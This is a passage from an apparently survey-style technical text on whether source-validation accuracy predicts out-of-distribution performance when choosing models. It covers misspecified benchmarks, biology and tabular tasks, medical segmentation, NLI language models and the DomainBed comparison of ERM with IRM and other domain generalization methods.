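Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues make a related argument about whole benchmarks. They call a benchmark misspecified if its shift does not make spurious correlations harmful. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that when these conditions hold, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy no longer rise together.

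A 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states such a condition in words. The relation between the spurious features and the label must reverse on the target, or its signal must become weak enough compared with the noise.

A small example shows how weak the signal has to become. Take a stable feature and a spurious one, each with class means of ±1 and independent normal noise with variance 1. On the target, the spurious feature's class means change to ±c, where a negative c means that they swap sides. One classifier uses only the stable feature, and the other adds the two features together. Their accuracies, in per cent, are:

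| Data | Stable feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 84.1 | 92.1 |
| Target, c = 0.5 | 84.1 | 85.6 |
| Target, c = 0 | 84.1 | 76.0 |
| Target, c = −1 | 84.1 | 50.0 |

The second classifier has a target probit of (1 + c)/√2, so it is less accurate than the first on the target only when c is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If a benchmark's shift halves the strength of the spurious feature, the classifier that uses this feature still ranks higher, although the feature has become much less reliable.

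Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then examined well-known datasets and found that most still have a rising line, which suggests that they are misspecified for this purpose. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the image datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, and the team also found that spurious correlations were a concern in the CivilComments text. The paper recommends prioritizing benchmarks without a rising line and looking for datasets that an outside event, such as a pandemic, has changed.

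The argument also affects a dispute about causal methods, which try to find features whose relation to the label stays the same. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) note in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that recent benchmark results have challenged the promise that causal modelling leads to robust generalization. If the benchmarks contain no harmful change in spurious features, causal methods have little opportunity to show a benefit.

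The line is an imperfect test of a benchmark. Its absence does not prove that spurious features are harmful, because differences between random seeds or a small number of microscope slides can also scatter the points, as on Camelyon17. Weak models in the pool can also produce a line even if the best models are in reverse order, as in the six-model example.

The recommendation itself is also open to objection. Many of these benchmarks use real changes of hospital, camera or year, so most deployments may involve mild shifts. If source accuracy predicts target accuracy across such changes, that is useful to a developer who expects a similar change. Choosing benchmarks because they lack a rising line would make source validation look worse than it usually is. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues attribute to Wenzel and colleagues the related view that a correlation is not spurious if it still holds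 in aggregate, and reply that a correlation can help on average while harming a particular group, such as people in an occupation where their gender is rare.

Both sides can be right. An average over representative target data is the right measure for predicting overall accuracy in a similar deployment, but a poor measure of whether a model is safe for patients who differ from the majority. Stanford HAI describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs that had learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. If most patients with a collapsed lung in the target data already have a tube, relying on tubes will raise average accuracy there too, but the model will fail on untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis matters most.

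Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues recommend evaluating models separately on large OODSelect subsets. But the search picks examples on which ordinary models with high source accuracy do relatively badly, so a new method may look better on them simply because it makes different mistakes. Researchers would need to check its results on new images of the same kind. OODSelect also requires target labels and hundreds of trained models. It can help researchers examine a benchmark, but a developer without target labels cannot use it to choose a model.

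## Biology, medical images, tables and text

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. Studies in other fields also find that source validation works under some shifts and fails under others. They identify two new causes of failure: targets outside the range of the training data, and collapsed candidate models that predict the same value for every input.

Nagarsekar and colleagues compared source and target rankings on eight prediction tasks in biology. For each task, they trained 48 small fully connected networks that differed in learning rate, weight decay, dropout, width and depth, and repeated this 20 or 30 times with new settings and seeds. The networks predict quantities rather than classes, so rho compares their rankings by squared error on validation data and on the target.

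Five of the tasks predict either how easily a chemical compound crosses a layer of intestinal cells (Caco2) or how well it dissolves in fats (Lipophilicity). Rho ranged from 0.44 to 0.77, lower than in Zaveri's image searches, but the shift explains little of the difference. When Nagarsekar and colleagues increased the shift step by step, rho fell from 0.52 to 0.40 on Caco2 and from 0.74 to 0.64 on Lipophilicity. Most of the disagreement between the rankings was therefore present without any shift, and probably came from noise in the measured errors.

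One Lipophilicity task was designed to make source validation fail. The validation compounds had the same kinds of core structure as the training compounds, while the target compounds had new ones. Rho was still 0.72.

Source validation did much worse on the three remaining tasks. One predicts how strongly drugs act on cancer cells, for drugs that are absent from the training data. The other two predict how well altered versions of a protein work, a quantity called fitness. The errors below are in units of the variance of the training values:

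| Task | What is new in the target | Rho | Error of the chosen network | Regret | Gain over a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity | Core structures | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Drug response | Drugs | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Amylase | Positions of the mutations | 0.01 | 2.58 | 0.83 | −0.07 |
| Hydrophobic Core | Fitter variants | −0.10 | 22.92 | 2.24 | 0.23 |

On Lipophilicity, selecting models by source validation gave most of the available improvement over a random pick. On drug response and Hydrophobic Core it gave only about a tenth of the available improvement, and on Amylase it did slightly worse than a random pick.

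A difficult target set does not by itself make the ranking unreliable. In another experiment on the drug data, Nagarsekar and colleagues put the examples on which every network had large errors into the target set and the easier ones into the validation set. They expected this to ruin the ranking, but rho rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in one repetition and 0.71 in another. The same examples were hard for all the networks, so moving them raised every network's target error by a similar amount. Because the split depends on the networks' own errors, these values do not show how well selection would work on real new drugs.

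### Targets beyond the training range

In Hydrophobic Core, the training data contain only the less fit half of 24,935 protein variants, and the target data contain the fitter half. This split imitates a common aim in protein design, finding variants better than any measured so far. The validation variants also come from the less fit half, so validation error cannot measure how well a network extrapolates.

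A small example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a model has a noisy reading x of the true fitness y, where the noise has variance 1, and predicts b·x. Its mean squared error is

(1 − b)² · E[y²] + b²,

where E[y²] is the average of y². In the source, y has mean 0 and variance 1, so E[y²] is 1. In the target, every variant has y = 3, so E[y²] is 9.

| b | Source error | Target error |
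|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 1.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

A small b pulls predictions towards the training average. This reduces the effect of noise on the source but makes the model badly underestimate the target variants. The ranking reverses even though there is no spurious feature and x measures y equally well in both sets.

The settings of the best networks partly fit this explanation. Compared with the network selected by source validation, the one that performed best on the target typically had about twice the learning rate, four times the width, and less dropout and weight decay. Dropout and weight decay restrain a network, much as a small b does. The experiment did not separate their effects from those of width and learning rate, so the exact mechanism remains uncertain.

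Increasing the search for low validation error from 8 to 48 candidates did not improve the target result on Hydrophobic Core, though it did on most of the other tasks. When Nagarsekar and colleagues fixed the architecture at two layers of 256 units, selecting by source validation gave an error of 23.2, compared with 22.7 for a random pick.

Even the best network in the pool extrapolated poorly. Its typical error was about 4.5 standard deviations of the training values, compared with 4.8 for the chosen network and 5.5 for always predicting the training average. Selection also made little difference to how well the predictions ordered the variants, which may matter more to a protein designer than their exact fitness. The correlation between predicted and measured fitness was 0.32 for the chosen network and 0.31 for a random pick.

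### Networks that predict a constant

On Amylase, a dataset of variants of a starch-digesting enzyme, rho was −0.75 before Nagarsekar and colleagues removed the collapsed networks. In these networks, most hidden units output zero for every training example the researchers checked. About a quarter of the candidates gave exactly the same prediction for every target variant.

The collapsed networks, which always predicted the training average, ranked near the bottom on validation data, where the working networks had learned something useful. They ranked near the top on the Amylase target because the working networks were so inaccurate there. Always predicting the training average gave an error of about 1.15 on that target, compared with 2.54 for the network with the lowest validation error.

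Two such groups can produce a strong negative correlation even if source error doesn't predict target performance within either group. Suppose four working networks rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the source and 6, 8, 5 and 7 on the target. Four collapsed networks rank 5, 6, 7 and 8 on the source and 2, 4, 1 and 3 on the target. Rho is zero within each group but −0.76 across all eight networks. Including broken models usually raises rho, though.

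Nagarsekar and colleagues then removed every network that gave constant predictions or had more than half of its hidden units inactive. This typically left 11 of the 48 candidates, and rho rose to 0.01. They chose the rule after seeing the Amylase results, so the higher rho depends on an unplanned decision.

In 18 of the 20 repetitions, none of the remaining networks had a lower target error than the training average, so the value near zero doesn't show that source validation missed good models. The chosen networks' predictions had a correlation of only 0.01 with measured fitness. None of the candidates was useful, so a developer would need a different kind of model for this task.

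Neither explanation fits the drug-response result, because very few of its networks had collapsed and the best settings did not differ from the chosen ones in a consistent direction. All these results come from simple networks with basic descriptions of molecules and proteins. On the compound tasks, the chosen networks performed much worse than the best published models, so a pool of stronger models might rank differently.

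### More rows, larger disagreements

*On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko, 2026) tested whether the choice of validation data matters more as the training set grows. The eight datasets cover cooking times, delivery times, route planning, weather, financial markets, flight delays, bank fraud and search results. The authors varied the training set from 10,000 rows to around 10 million. In seven datasets, the target data comes from a later period than the training data. In the search dataset, it contains new queries from a different distribution.

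They tuned a fully connected network and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. For each training size they tried 100 settings and chose among them in two ways. The first was source validation, which used rows held out from the training period. The second used labelled rows from between the training period and the target period or, for search, other queries from the target's distribution. Whichever validation set they used also determined when training stopped.

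With small training sets, choosing models by source validation and choosing them on the later rows usually gave similar target results. The results began to diverge at about one million rows. As the data grew, networks chosen by source validation kept improving on the source but got worse on the target for weather, flight delays and cooking times. Networks chosen on the later rows generally improved or levelled off. For LightGBM, source validation mostly led to smaller improvements or a milder decline.

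Rubachev and colleagues plot these losses but don't list their sizes. For models tuned on later rows, increasing the cooking-time training set from 10,000 rows to 9 million lowered the network's typical target error from 0.490 to 0.476, or by less than 3%. A small loss from poor selection could therefore cancel much of the benefit of collecting 900 times as much data.

Network size explains part of the divergence. In a separate experiment, Rubachev and colleagues trained 95,700 networks with between about 10,000 and 10 million parameters. On source data, larger networks did better on almost all the datasets, and their advantage grew with the number of training rows. On target data, increasing the size beyond about 100,000 parameters brought little consistent benefit on most datasets. As the training set grows, source validation therefore increasingly favours large networks, even though their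 extra size usually does not help on the target.

Rubachev and colleagues compare their result with experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, in which more data with noisy labels raised source accuracy and lowered target accuracy. Rubachev and colleagues did not test whether noisy labels caused the decline in their own data.

More source data can also worsen performance even without model selection. Rubachev and colleagues tested pretrained models that take the training rows as input and make predictions without further training or tuning. One of these, the medium version of Kumo Tabular, reached an average precision of 0.363 on flight delays with 80,000 rows, but only 0.351 with 640,000. Average precision is higher when a model ranks delayed flights above punctual ones. Selection did matter for the tuned networks, which performed better with later validation data even though the training rows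 and the search were the same.

The later rows resemble the target more closely, so they are not strictly source validation data. But a developer who expects a change over time can often get such rows without future data, by holding out the most recent labelled period.

### Outlining lesions

Medical image segmentation means marking which pixels belong to a structure, such as a tumour. The usual score is the *Dice coefficient*, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

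Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, trained models to outline polyps in colonoscopy images, lesions in breast ultrasound and lesions in skin photographs. They chose all settings on source data and later checked whether other settings would have done better on images from other collections. In five of six searches, another setting did better on at least one of those collections.

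That sounds worse for source validation than it is. In one of the five, they tuned the learning rate of DINOv2, a network pretrained on 142 million images without labels. They adapted it to polyps with a method called BitFit, which changes only the constants (biases) added inside the network. The Dice scores were:

| Learning rate | Source validation | CVC-ColonDB | ETIS | CVC-T | Average of the three targets |
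|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.896 | 0.720 | 0.687 | 0.863 | 0.757 |
| 0.01 | 0.887 | 0.726 | 0.651 | 0.856 | 0.744 |
| 0.0003 | 0.883 | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.859 | 0.736 |
| 0.003 | 0.871 | 0.729 | 0.569 | 0.827 | 0.709 |

Of the four rates, 0.001 had the best source validation score. On CVC-ColonDB it scored 0.009 below the best rate, but that rate was by far the worst on ETIS. The validation scores rank the four rates in the same order as their average scores over the three targets.

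Picking the best setting on every target is hard. A rule with a 70% chance of picking the best setting on each of three independent targets would pick the best on all three only 34% of the time. The losses were also within the noise. In the skin search, the chosen learning rate lost 0.008 on one target and 0.002 on average, but when Kutlusan and Li repeated one run with the same seed, its target score changed by up to 0.013.

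The losses were much larger when the candidates were different kinds of model. For breast ultrasound, Kutlusan and Li compared two networks trained from scratch, a U-Net and a version with residual connections, with adapted versions of DINOv2. One version used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the network, and the other used BitFit:

| Model | Source | BrEaST | BUS-UCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
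| Residual U-Net | 0.824 | 0.646 | 0.598 |
| Plain U-Net | 0.818 | 0.655 | 0.632 |
| DINOv2 with LoRA | 0.803 | 0.713 | 0.705 |
| DINOv2 with BitFit | 0.785 | 0.734 | 0.745 |

Among these four models, both target rankings are the exact reverse of the source ranking. Choosing the residual U-Net gives a regret of 0.087 on BrEaST and 0.147 on BUS-UCLM, well above the noise.

The correlation again depends on which weak models are in the pool. A fifth model, with DINOv2's pretrained weights left unchanged, scored lowest on both the source (0.649) and BrEaST (0.610). Adding it raises rho on BrEaST from −1 to 0 but does not change the regret.

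The source set in the breast comparison contains only 54 images, Kutlusan and Li also used it to decide when to stop training, and they ran each model only once, so the order of the two U-Nets on the source could easily be noise. But the adapted network beat both U-Nets on all eight target sets in the study, including those for polyps and skin. Varied pretraining data seem to help more on new collections than on the source, as in the comparison of CLIP with ordinary ImageNet models.

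### Equal scores on sentence pairs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). The resulting models' in-distribution accuracies all lay between 83.6% and 84.8%.

They then tested the models on HANS, a dataset that exposes models relying on superficial cues. One such cue is word overlap. A sentence that reuses the words of another often follows from it, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. This is an extreme case of underspecification, because the models' source accuracy varied by only 1.2 points.

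A later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), found that the 100 models had learned two distinct kinds of solution rather than random variations on one. Some models used sentence structure, while others largely ignored word order, and the two groups occupy separate regions of the loss landscape. Both groups do about equally well on MNLI, so a larger validation set of the same sort would probably not distinguish them.

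Validation results can also be uninformative for ranking nearly identical runs when the distribution doesn't change. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-Base on MRPC, where a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The 15% of runs with the best validation results scored only 0.09 points above average on the ordinary test set. With a perfect ranking and normally distributed test scores, the advantage would have been about 1.2 points.

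These runs differed little in true quality. The paper estimates a standard deviation of 0.21 points between runs once the noise from the limited test set is removed, so a developer who chose badly among them would lose almost nothing. On HANS, a bad choice could leave the developer with a model that doesn't work.

### Larger language models

*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* tested seven larger language models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 128 examples from MNLI, kept the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy, and tested it on seven other datasets of sentence pairs. They removed the examples labelled neutral, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

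OPT 30B had the highest source accuracy, 89.0%, followed by OLMo2 32B with 87.4%. The published averages over three runs give the following values for rho across the seven models, and for the regret from choosing OPT 30B:

| Target | Rho | OPT 30B (%) | OLMo2 32B (%) | Regret (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.96 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 0 |
| HANS | 0.93 | 59.3 | 61.5 | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 0.89 | 86.8 | 81.8 | 0 |
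| SciTail | 0.43 | 74.7 | 53.7 | 0 |
| ANLI | 0.36 | 53.0 | 68.3 | 15.3 |
| PAWS | 0.04 | 48.6 | 66.9 | 18.3 |
| WNLI | −0.09 | 50.7 | 68.2 | 17.5 |

Source accuracy is a good guide on three targets and nearly useless on two. On ANLI, PAWS and WNLI, all the OPT models were close to chance, whatever their source accuracy, while OLMo2 32B scored 67% or 68%. The large regrets therefore come mainly from a difference between the two families that MNLI accuracy did not reflect.

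When the models were fine-tuned on SNLI instead, OLMo2 32B had the highest source accuracy (98.0%) and was the best model on five of the seven targets. It trailed the best model by 1.9 points on MNLI and by 16.1 points on SciTail. Neither of the two leading models was the better choice for every target, so no ranking based on source accuracy alone could have been right for all of them.

These figures are uncertain because runs of the same model varied widely with so few training examples. OLMo2 32B's accuracy on MNLI had a standard deviation of 12 points. The order of the top two models on MNLI could easily have been different.

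The researchers also followed accuracy during individual training runs. In-domain accuracy tracked target accuracy to some extent, but OPT's target accuracy rose and fell unpredictably. After correcting for in-domain accuracy, they found that some pairs of targets were positively correlated and others negatively, and the sign for a given pair could change with the model. A checkpoint that did better than expected on one shifted dataset therefore did not reliably do so on another. This is less encouraging than Wenzel and colleagues' finding that labelled images from a third domain improved selection, but the researchers here compared checkpoints within a run rather than separately trained candidates.

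## DomainBed: why source validation keeps standard training in front

A selection rule can also affect which training method looks best. To compare two methods, researchers train several candidates with each, use the rule to keep one per method, and compare the target accuracies of those two. If the rule tends to discard the candidates that make a new method worthwhile, the method will look no better than standard training (ERM). Some researchers suspect that this happened in DomainBed.

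### The comparison

The first version of DomainBed, from 2020, contained nine methods and seven image datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used each domain of a dataset as the target in turn. For each method and target, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings, trained a network with each setting on 80% of the source data, and used the other 20% for selection. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, so that the error bars would reflect the randomness of the search. They trained 45,900 networks in total, mostly ResNet-50s, with a smaller network for the two datasets of digits.

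With source validation, the average target accuracies over the seven datasets were:

| Method | How it differs from ERM | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CORAL | Matches the mean and covariance of the features across domains | 67.2 |
| Mixup | Trains on blends of images from different domains | 67.1 |
| ERM | | 67.0 |
| MLDG | Simulates a change of domain during training | 66.8 |
| MMD | Matches the features across domains with another distance, the maximum mean discrepancy | 66.8 |
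| DANN | Learns features from which a second network cannot tell the domain | 66.4 |
| C-DANN | Does the same within each class | 66.1 |
| Invariant risk minimization (IRM) | Looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in every domain | 66.0 |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to domains with larger errors | 65.5 |

CORAL, the best rival, beat ERM by 0.2 points. The version that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published at ICLR 2021 covers fourteen methods and 58,000 networks. CORAL was again the best in that version, averaging 67.5% accuracy to ERM's 66.6%. No method's improvement over ERM was statistically significant.

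*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* also states that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any of its three selection rules, but its results table shows CORAL averaging 65.0% and ERM 63.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of method. Replacing a ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.8 points, about four times CORAL's lead under source validation.

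### How the rule could favour ERM

ERM minimizes the same source error that source validation measures on held-out examples. Many of the other methods minimize source error plus a penalty. The usual form of IRM, for example, minimizes

Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Here R_e(Φ) is the loss in source domain e of a network with outputs Φ, and w is a number that multiplies those outputs. The gradient is zero when slightly rescaling the outputs would not lower the loss in that domain. On Colored MNIST, a network that uses only colour cannot make the gradient zero in both source domains, because colour is more reliable in one than in the other and the network would need to be more confident there. A large λ therefore pushes the network to use shape. If λ is zero, the formula is the same as ERM.

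Suppose a developer tries four values of λ on data with an unstable cue and gets these invented accuracies, in per cent:

| λ | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 60 |
| 1 | 89 | 63 |
| 10 | 87 | 70 |
| 100 | 82 | 72 |

Source validation selects λ = 0, which turns the method into ERM. A benchmark would then report a tie at 60%, even though the search had produced a network with 72% target accuracy. A developer who pooled the models from both methods and chose by source accuracy would also choose an ERM model.

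There is some evidence that source validation favors settings that reduce other methods to standard training (ERM). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain that most methods can match ERM because some of their settings make them behave like it. On Camelyon17, Makino and colleagues found that source validation turned their penalty off completely, which lowered performance by almost 11 points.

Source validation can also lead to too little regularization when ERM is the only method. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) trained linear classifiers on fixed image features from the DomainBed datasets and compared two ways of choosing regularization strength. Validation on whole held-out domains led to similar or stronger regularization than source validation, and to similar or better target accuracy.

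Li and colleagues go further and suggest that DomainBed may underestimate how well many existing methods perform, largely because of spurious correlations in the validation images.

### Source error and domain discrepancy

Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, give this argument a mathematical form. Let f be the part of a network that turns an image into features, and keep the final classifier fixed. Let C(f) be the classification error on the source, and D(f) the divergence between source and target in the joint distribution of features and labels. Define

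T(Δ) = the smallest D(f) among all f with C(f) ≤ Δ.

They prove that T never rises as Δ grows, and that T is convex if the divergence is convex. T cannot rise because a looser limit on the error leaves more choices of f to minimize over. When T is convex, if it falls at all, it falls fastest where Δ is smallest, so the last reductions in source error add the most discrepancy for their size.

The theorem doesn't prove that a trade-off exists on any particular dataset, because T can be flat. If the features that predict best on the source are also stable, one network can have both the lowest error and the lowest discrepancy. Lyu and colleagues state that minimizing both at once is impossible, which is stronger than what they prove. Low discrepancy also doesn't guarantee high target accuracy. A network that computes the same features for every image has no discrepancy if each class is equally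 common in both distributions, but it cannot tell the classes apart.

From this they derive a selection rule, which picks the model with the lowest value of

0.8 × classification loss + 0.2 × discrepancy between the source domains.

They measure the discrepancy with the maximum mean discrepancy of the features. They also consider only models between the 5th and 50th percentiles of validation loss, which excludes the very best on the source. They tested the rule on twelve DomainBed methods, not including ERM. The accuracies below are averages over the twelve:

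| Dataset | Methods that improved | Source validation | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 of 12 | 84.4 | 84.0 |
| VLCS | 8 of 12 | 78.0 | 78.5 |
| Colored MNIST, misleading target only | 9 of 12 | 10.2 | 11.4 |

On PACS, most methods improved, but the average fell because three methods lost between 2.6 and 4.4 points. On Colored MNIST, the highest score under the new rule was 15.6%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing.

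The choice of discrepancy probably explains the small gain on Colored MNIST. The maximum mean discrepancy, as used here, compares features between domains without using the labels. About half the digits are red in every domain, so a network that uses only colour produces nearly the same feature distribution in each and receives almost no penalty. The criterion of Ye, Xie and colleagues compares features among examples with the same label, so it detects the change in colour.

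### Testing the explanation

If source validation hides the advantages of other methods, those methods should gain more than ERM when researchers select on the target instead. In DomainBed, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report scores from using held-out target images to select among the 20 final networks of each search. A developer without target labels cannot select this way, but the scores are a useful measure of how good the available candidates were.

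The table gives the scores from the first version, with Colored MNIST separated from the average of the other six datasets:

| Method | Colored MNIST, source validation | Colored MNIST, target selection | Other six, source validation | Other six, target selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 70.7 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 70.2 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| MMD | 51.8 | 63.4 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| C-DANN | 51.9 | 62.0 | 68.5 | 69.9 |
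| Group DRO | 52.0 | 61.2 | 67.8 | 69.6 |
| Mixup | 51.9 | 58.4 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| MLDG | 51.6 | 58.4 | 69.3 | 70.8 |
| DANN | 51.5 | 58.3 | 68.9 | 69.8 |
| CORAL | 51.7 | 57.6 | 69.8 | 71.0 |

The explanation fits Colored MNIST well, where the colour cue reverses the ranking. With source validation, all nine methods score within half a point of each other. Selecting on the target instead raises IRM by 18.4 points and ERM by only 6.5, so the IRM searches contained much better networks that source validation did not select.

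The explanation does not hold on the other six datasets, where target selection adds 1.2 points both to ERM and, on average, to the other eight methods. CORAL leads ERM by 0.3 points under both rules, and IRM trails ERM under both. About half of IRM's deficit under target selection comes from DomainNet, where it scores 36.0% and ERM scores 41.6%. Because these scores already use target selection, a better choice among IRM's candidates would not have closed the gap.

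The gain of 1.2 points is also close to the average regret of 0.9 points that Zaveri found within single-method searches. Source validation lowers accuracy a little on these datasets, but by about as much for ERM as for the other methods.

The later version has similar results. On Colored MNIST, selecting models on target data instead of source data raised IRM's accuracy from 52.0% to 67.7% and ERM's from 51.5% to 57.8%. On the other six datasets, CORAL led ERM by 1.1 points with source validation and 0.5 with target selection, so source validation did not shrink CORAL's lead.

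VLCS is a partial exception. In the first version, DANN and C-DANN beat ERM on VLCS by 1.3 and 0.8 points with source validation, and by 2.3 and 2.4 points with target selection. Their leads with target selection are almost the same in the later version. Source validation may therefore have understated the two methods' advantage on this dataset by one or two points.

The test can only measure how much better selection could improve accuracy among the networks that the searches produced. If the random settings never included the right penalty, neither rule could select it. Target selection is also not a strict upper limit, since ERM on Office-Home scored 67.5% with source validation and 67.1% with target selection.

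### Pretraining as another reason for the tie

If most of a model's target accuracy comes from pretraining, changing how it learns from the source domains will have little effect. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, compared two ways of adapting a ResNet-50 that had learned from ImageNet's labels. One retrained only the final layer on the source domains, and the other fine-tuned the whole network:

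| Dataset | Final layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 67.9 | 65.5 |
| VLCS | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| PACS | 67.3 | 85.3 |

On Office-Home, fine-tuning the whole of a network pretrained with ImageNet labels gave lower target accuracy than keeping its features fixed. When the network had been pretrained without labels, fine-tuning did much better than retraining only the final layer (57.3% against 43.4%). ImageNet's labels therefore provide much of what a model needs on Office-Home, which leaves little for a domain generalization method to improve. On PACS, fine-tuning adds 18 points, yet the methods still perform about as well as ERM.

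The tie may also reflect the lack of harmful cues in many benchmarks that Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues describe.

### Is one rule for every method fair?

The main argument for source validation is practical, since it needs no target data, anyone can apply it, and it treats every method the same way. A method that beats ERM only when tuned on the target doesn't help a developer who has no target labels. Zhang and colleagues make this point about Colored MNIST, where earlier work had tuned on the target domain and most of the reported gains disappeared without that tuning.

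Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also allow methods to use a different rule for choosing hyperparameters. They recommend that anyone proposing a method specify this rule, and they regard a method without one as incomplete. Researchers could then compare ERM tuned by source validation with IRM tuned on, for instance, the balanced validation set of Li and colleagues.

However, source validation can favor ERM even when it is used for every method, because both assume that source and target examples follow similar distributions. Domain generalization methods are designed for cases where that assumption fails.

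Leave-one-domain-out validation, the obvious alternative to source validation, did worse in DomainBed. In the first version, ERM averaged 63.8% with it and 67.0% with source validation. Colored MNIST accounts for 2.5 of those 3.2 points. It has only two source domains for each target, so leaving one out leaves a single domain for training, and methods that rely on comparing training domains can't do so. On the other six datasets, the difference averaged 0.8 points.

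Selecting on the target has the opposite problem, because it gives the method information it is not supposed to have. In the same study, Yu and colleagues measured this advantage on four groups of three target domains, two from DomainNet and two from NICO++, a large set of photographs of objects in different settings. Selecting separately for each target gained between 0.07 and 1.26 points over source validation. When the same model had to serve all three targets in a group, the gain shrank by 35% to 79%. They therefore recommend testing each model on several targets. The small gains are also further evidence that source validation loses little on datasets of this kind.

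### The dispute over *Back-to-Bones*

In *Back-to-Bones*, Angarano, Martini and colleagues (2024) concluded that ERM outperforms recent domain generalization methods when it starts from a competitive pretrained network and uses effective data augmentation, leaving those methods only "marginal room".

Teney and colleagues had already objected to an earlier version of Angarano and colleagues' study. Angarano and colleagues chose their models by source validation, so they discarded any model with higher target accuracy but lower source accuracy. They also trained every model for a fixed, large number of passes, although pretrained networks can lose robustness during fine-tuning. Teney and colleagues conclude that the study could not have found an improvement in target accuracy that requires lower source accuracy.

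They make a similar objection to Spawrious, an image benchmark with controlled spurious correlations. Its creators tuned every method for source accuracy, found that all reached 98–99%, and reported no correlation between source and target accuracy. The tuning left almost no variation in source accuracy, so a correlation would have been very hard to detect.

The objection is correct about what these studies could not find, but it does not show that any of the discarded models were better. DomainBed's target-selected scores are a partial check, and outside Colored MNIST and VLCS they give little sign of hidden advantages. The check is partial because these scores also come from networks at the end of training. If a network's target performance peaked early and then fell, neither study would have included the network at its peak.

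Angarano and colleagues' practical advice about pretrained networks is less open to this objection. A developer without target data would probably also select models by source validation accuracy, and would benefit from a stronger network even if a discarded model was better.

### ERM and IRM on text with a reversed cue

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, November 2026) compares ERM and IRM on data where the cue does become harmful. The three text tasks are judging whether a book review is helpful, assigning news articles to topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. Both methods trained the same linear classifier on features from DistilBERT, a small language model whose weights stayed fixed, so only the training objective differed.

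They created a misleading cue in three ways. In the first, they inserted words that depended on the label. In the second, the inserted words depended on a hidden variable that also influenced the label. In the third, they selected texts so that an existing property, such as length, went with the label. The strength of the cue differed between two source domains, and its relation to the label reversed on the target. The accuracies, in per cent, are averages over three seeds:

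| Cue | Task | ERM, source | IRM, source | ERM, target | IRM, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that depend on the label | Reviews | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| | News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| | Plots | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Words that depend on a hidden variable | Reviews | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| | News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
| | Plots | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
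| Selected texts | Reviews | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| | News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| | Plots | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

ERM has higher source accuracy but lower target accuracy in all nine settings. A developer choosing between the two by source accuracy would pick ERM every time, with an average regret of 32.5 points.

These figures make IRM look somewhat better than it would be in practice. Grunenwald and colleagues chose its penalty weight, λ = 100, by comparing target accuracies for four values between 50 and 125. When words depend on the label and there is 20% label noise, the choice among these four hardly matters, because all of them beat ERM by at least 34 points. But a developer without target data would also have to rule out much smaller values of λ, and would probably choose one of those if selecting by source accuracy.

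The results for the hidden variable are less certain. In the separate experiments used to choose λ, ERM had higher target accuracy than IRM for this type of cue on every task, at every noise level and for every λ. In the published main results, IRM is ahead, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

Results from the same experiments match the Colored MNIST arithmetic, where the cue reversed the ranking only when label noise was high. On the news task with label-dependent words, ERM's target accuracy without label noise was 80.7%, and IRM's was 73.3% at λ = 100. With 25% label noise, ERM fell to 30.9%, while IRM reached 80.5%.

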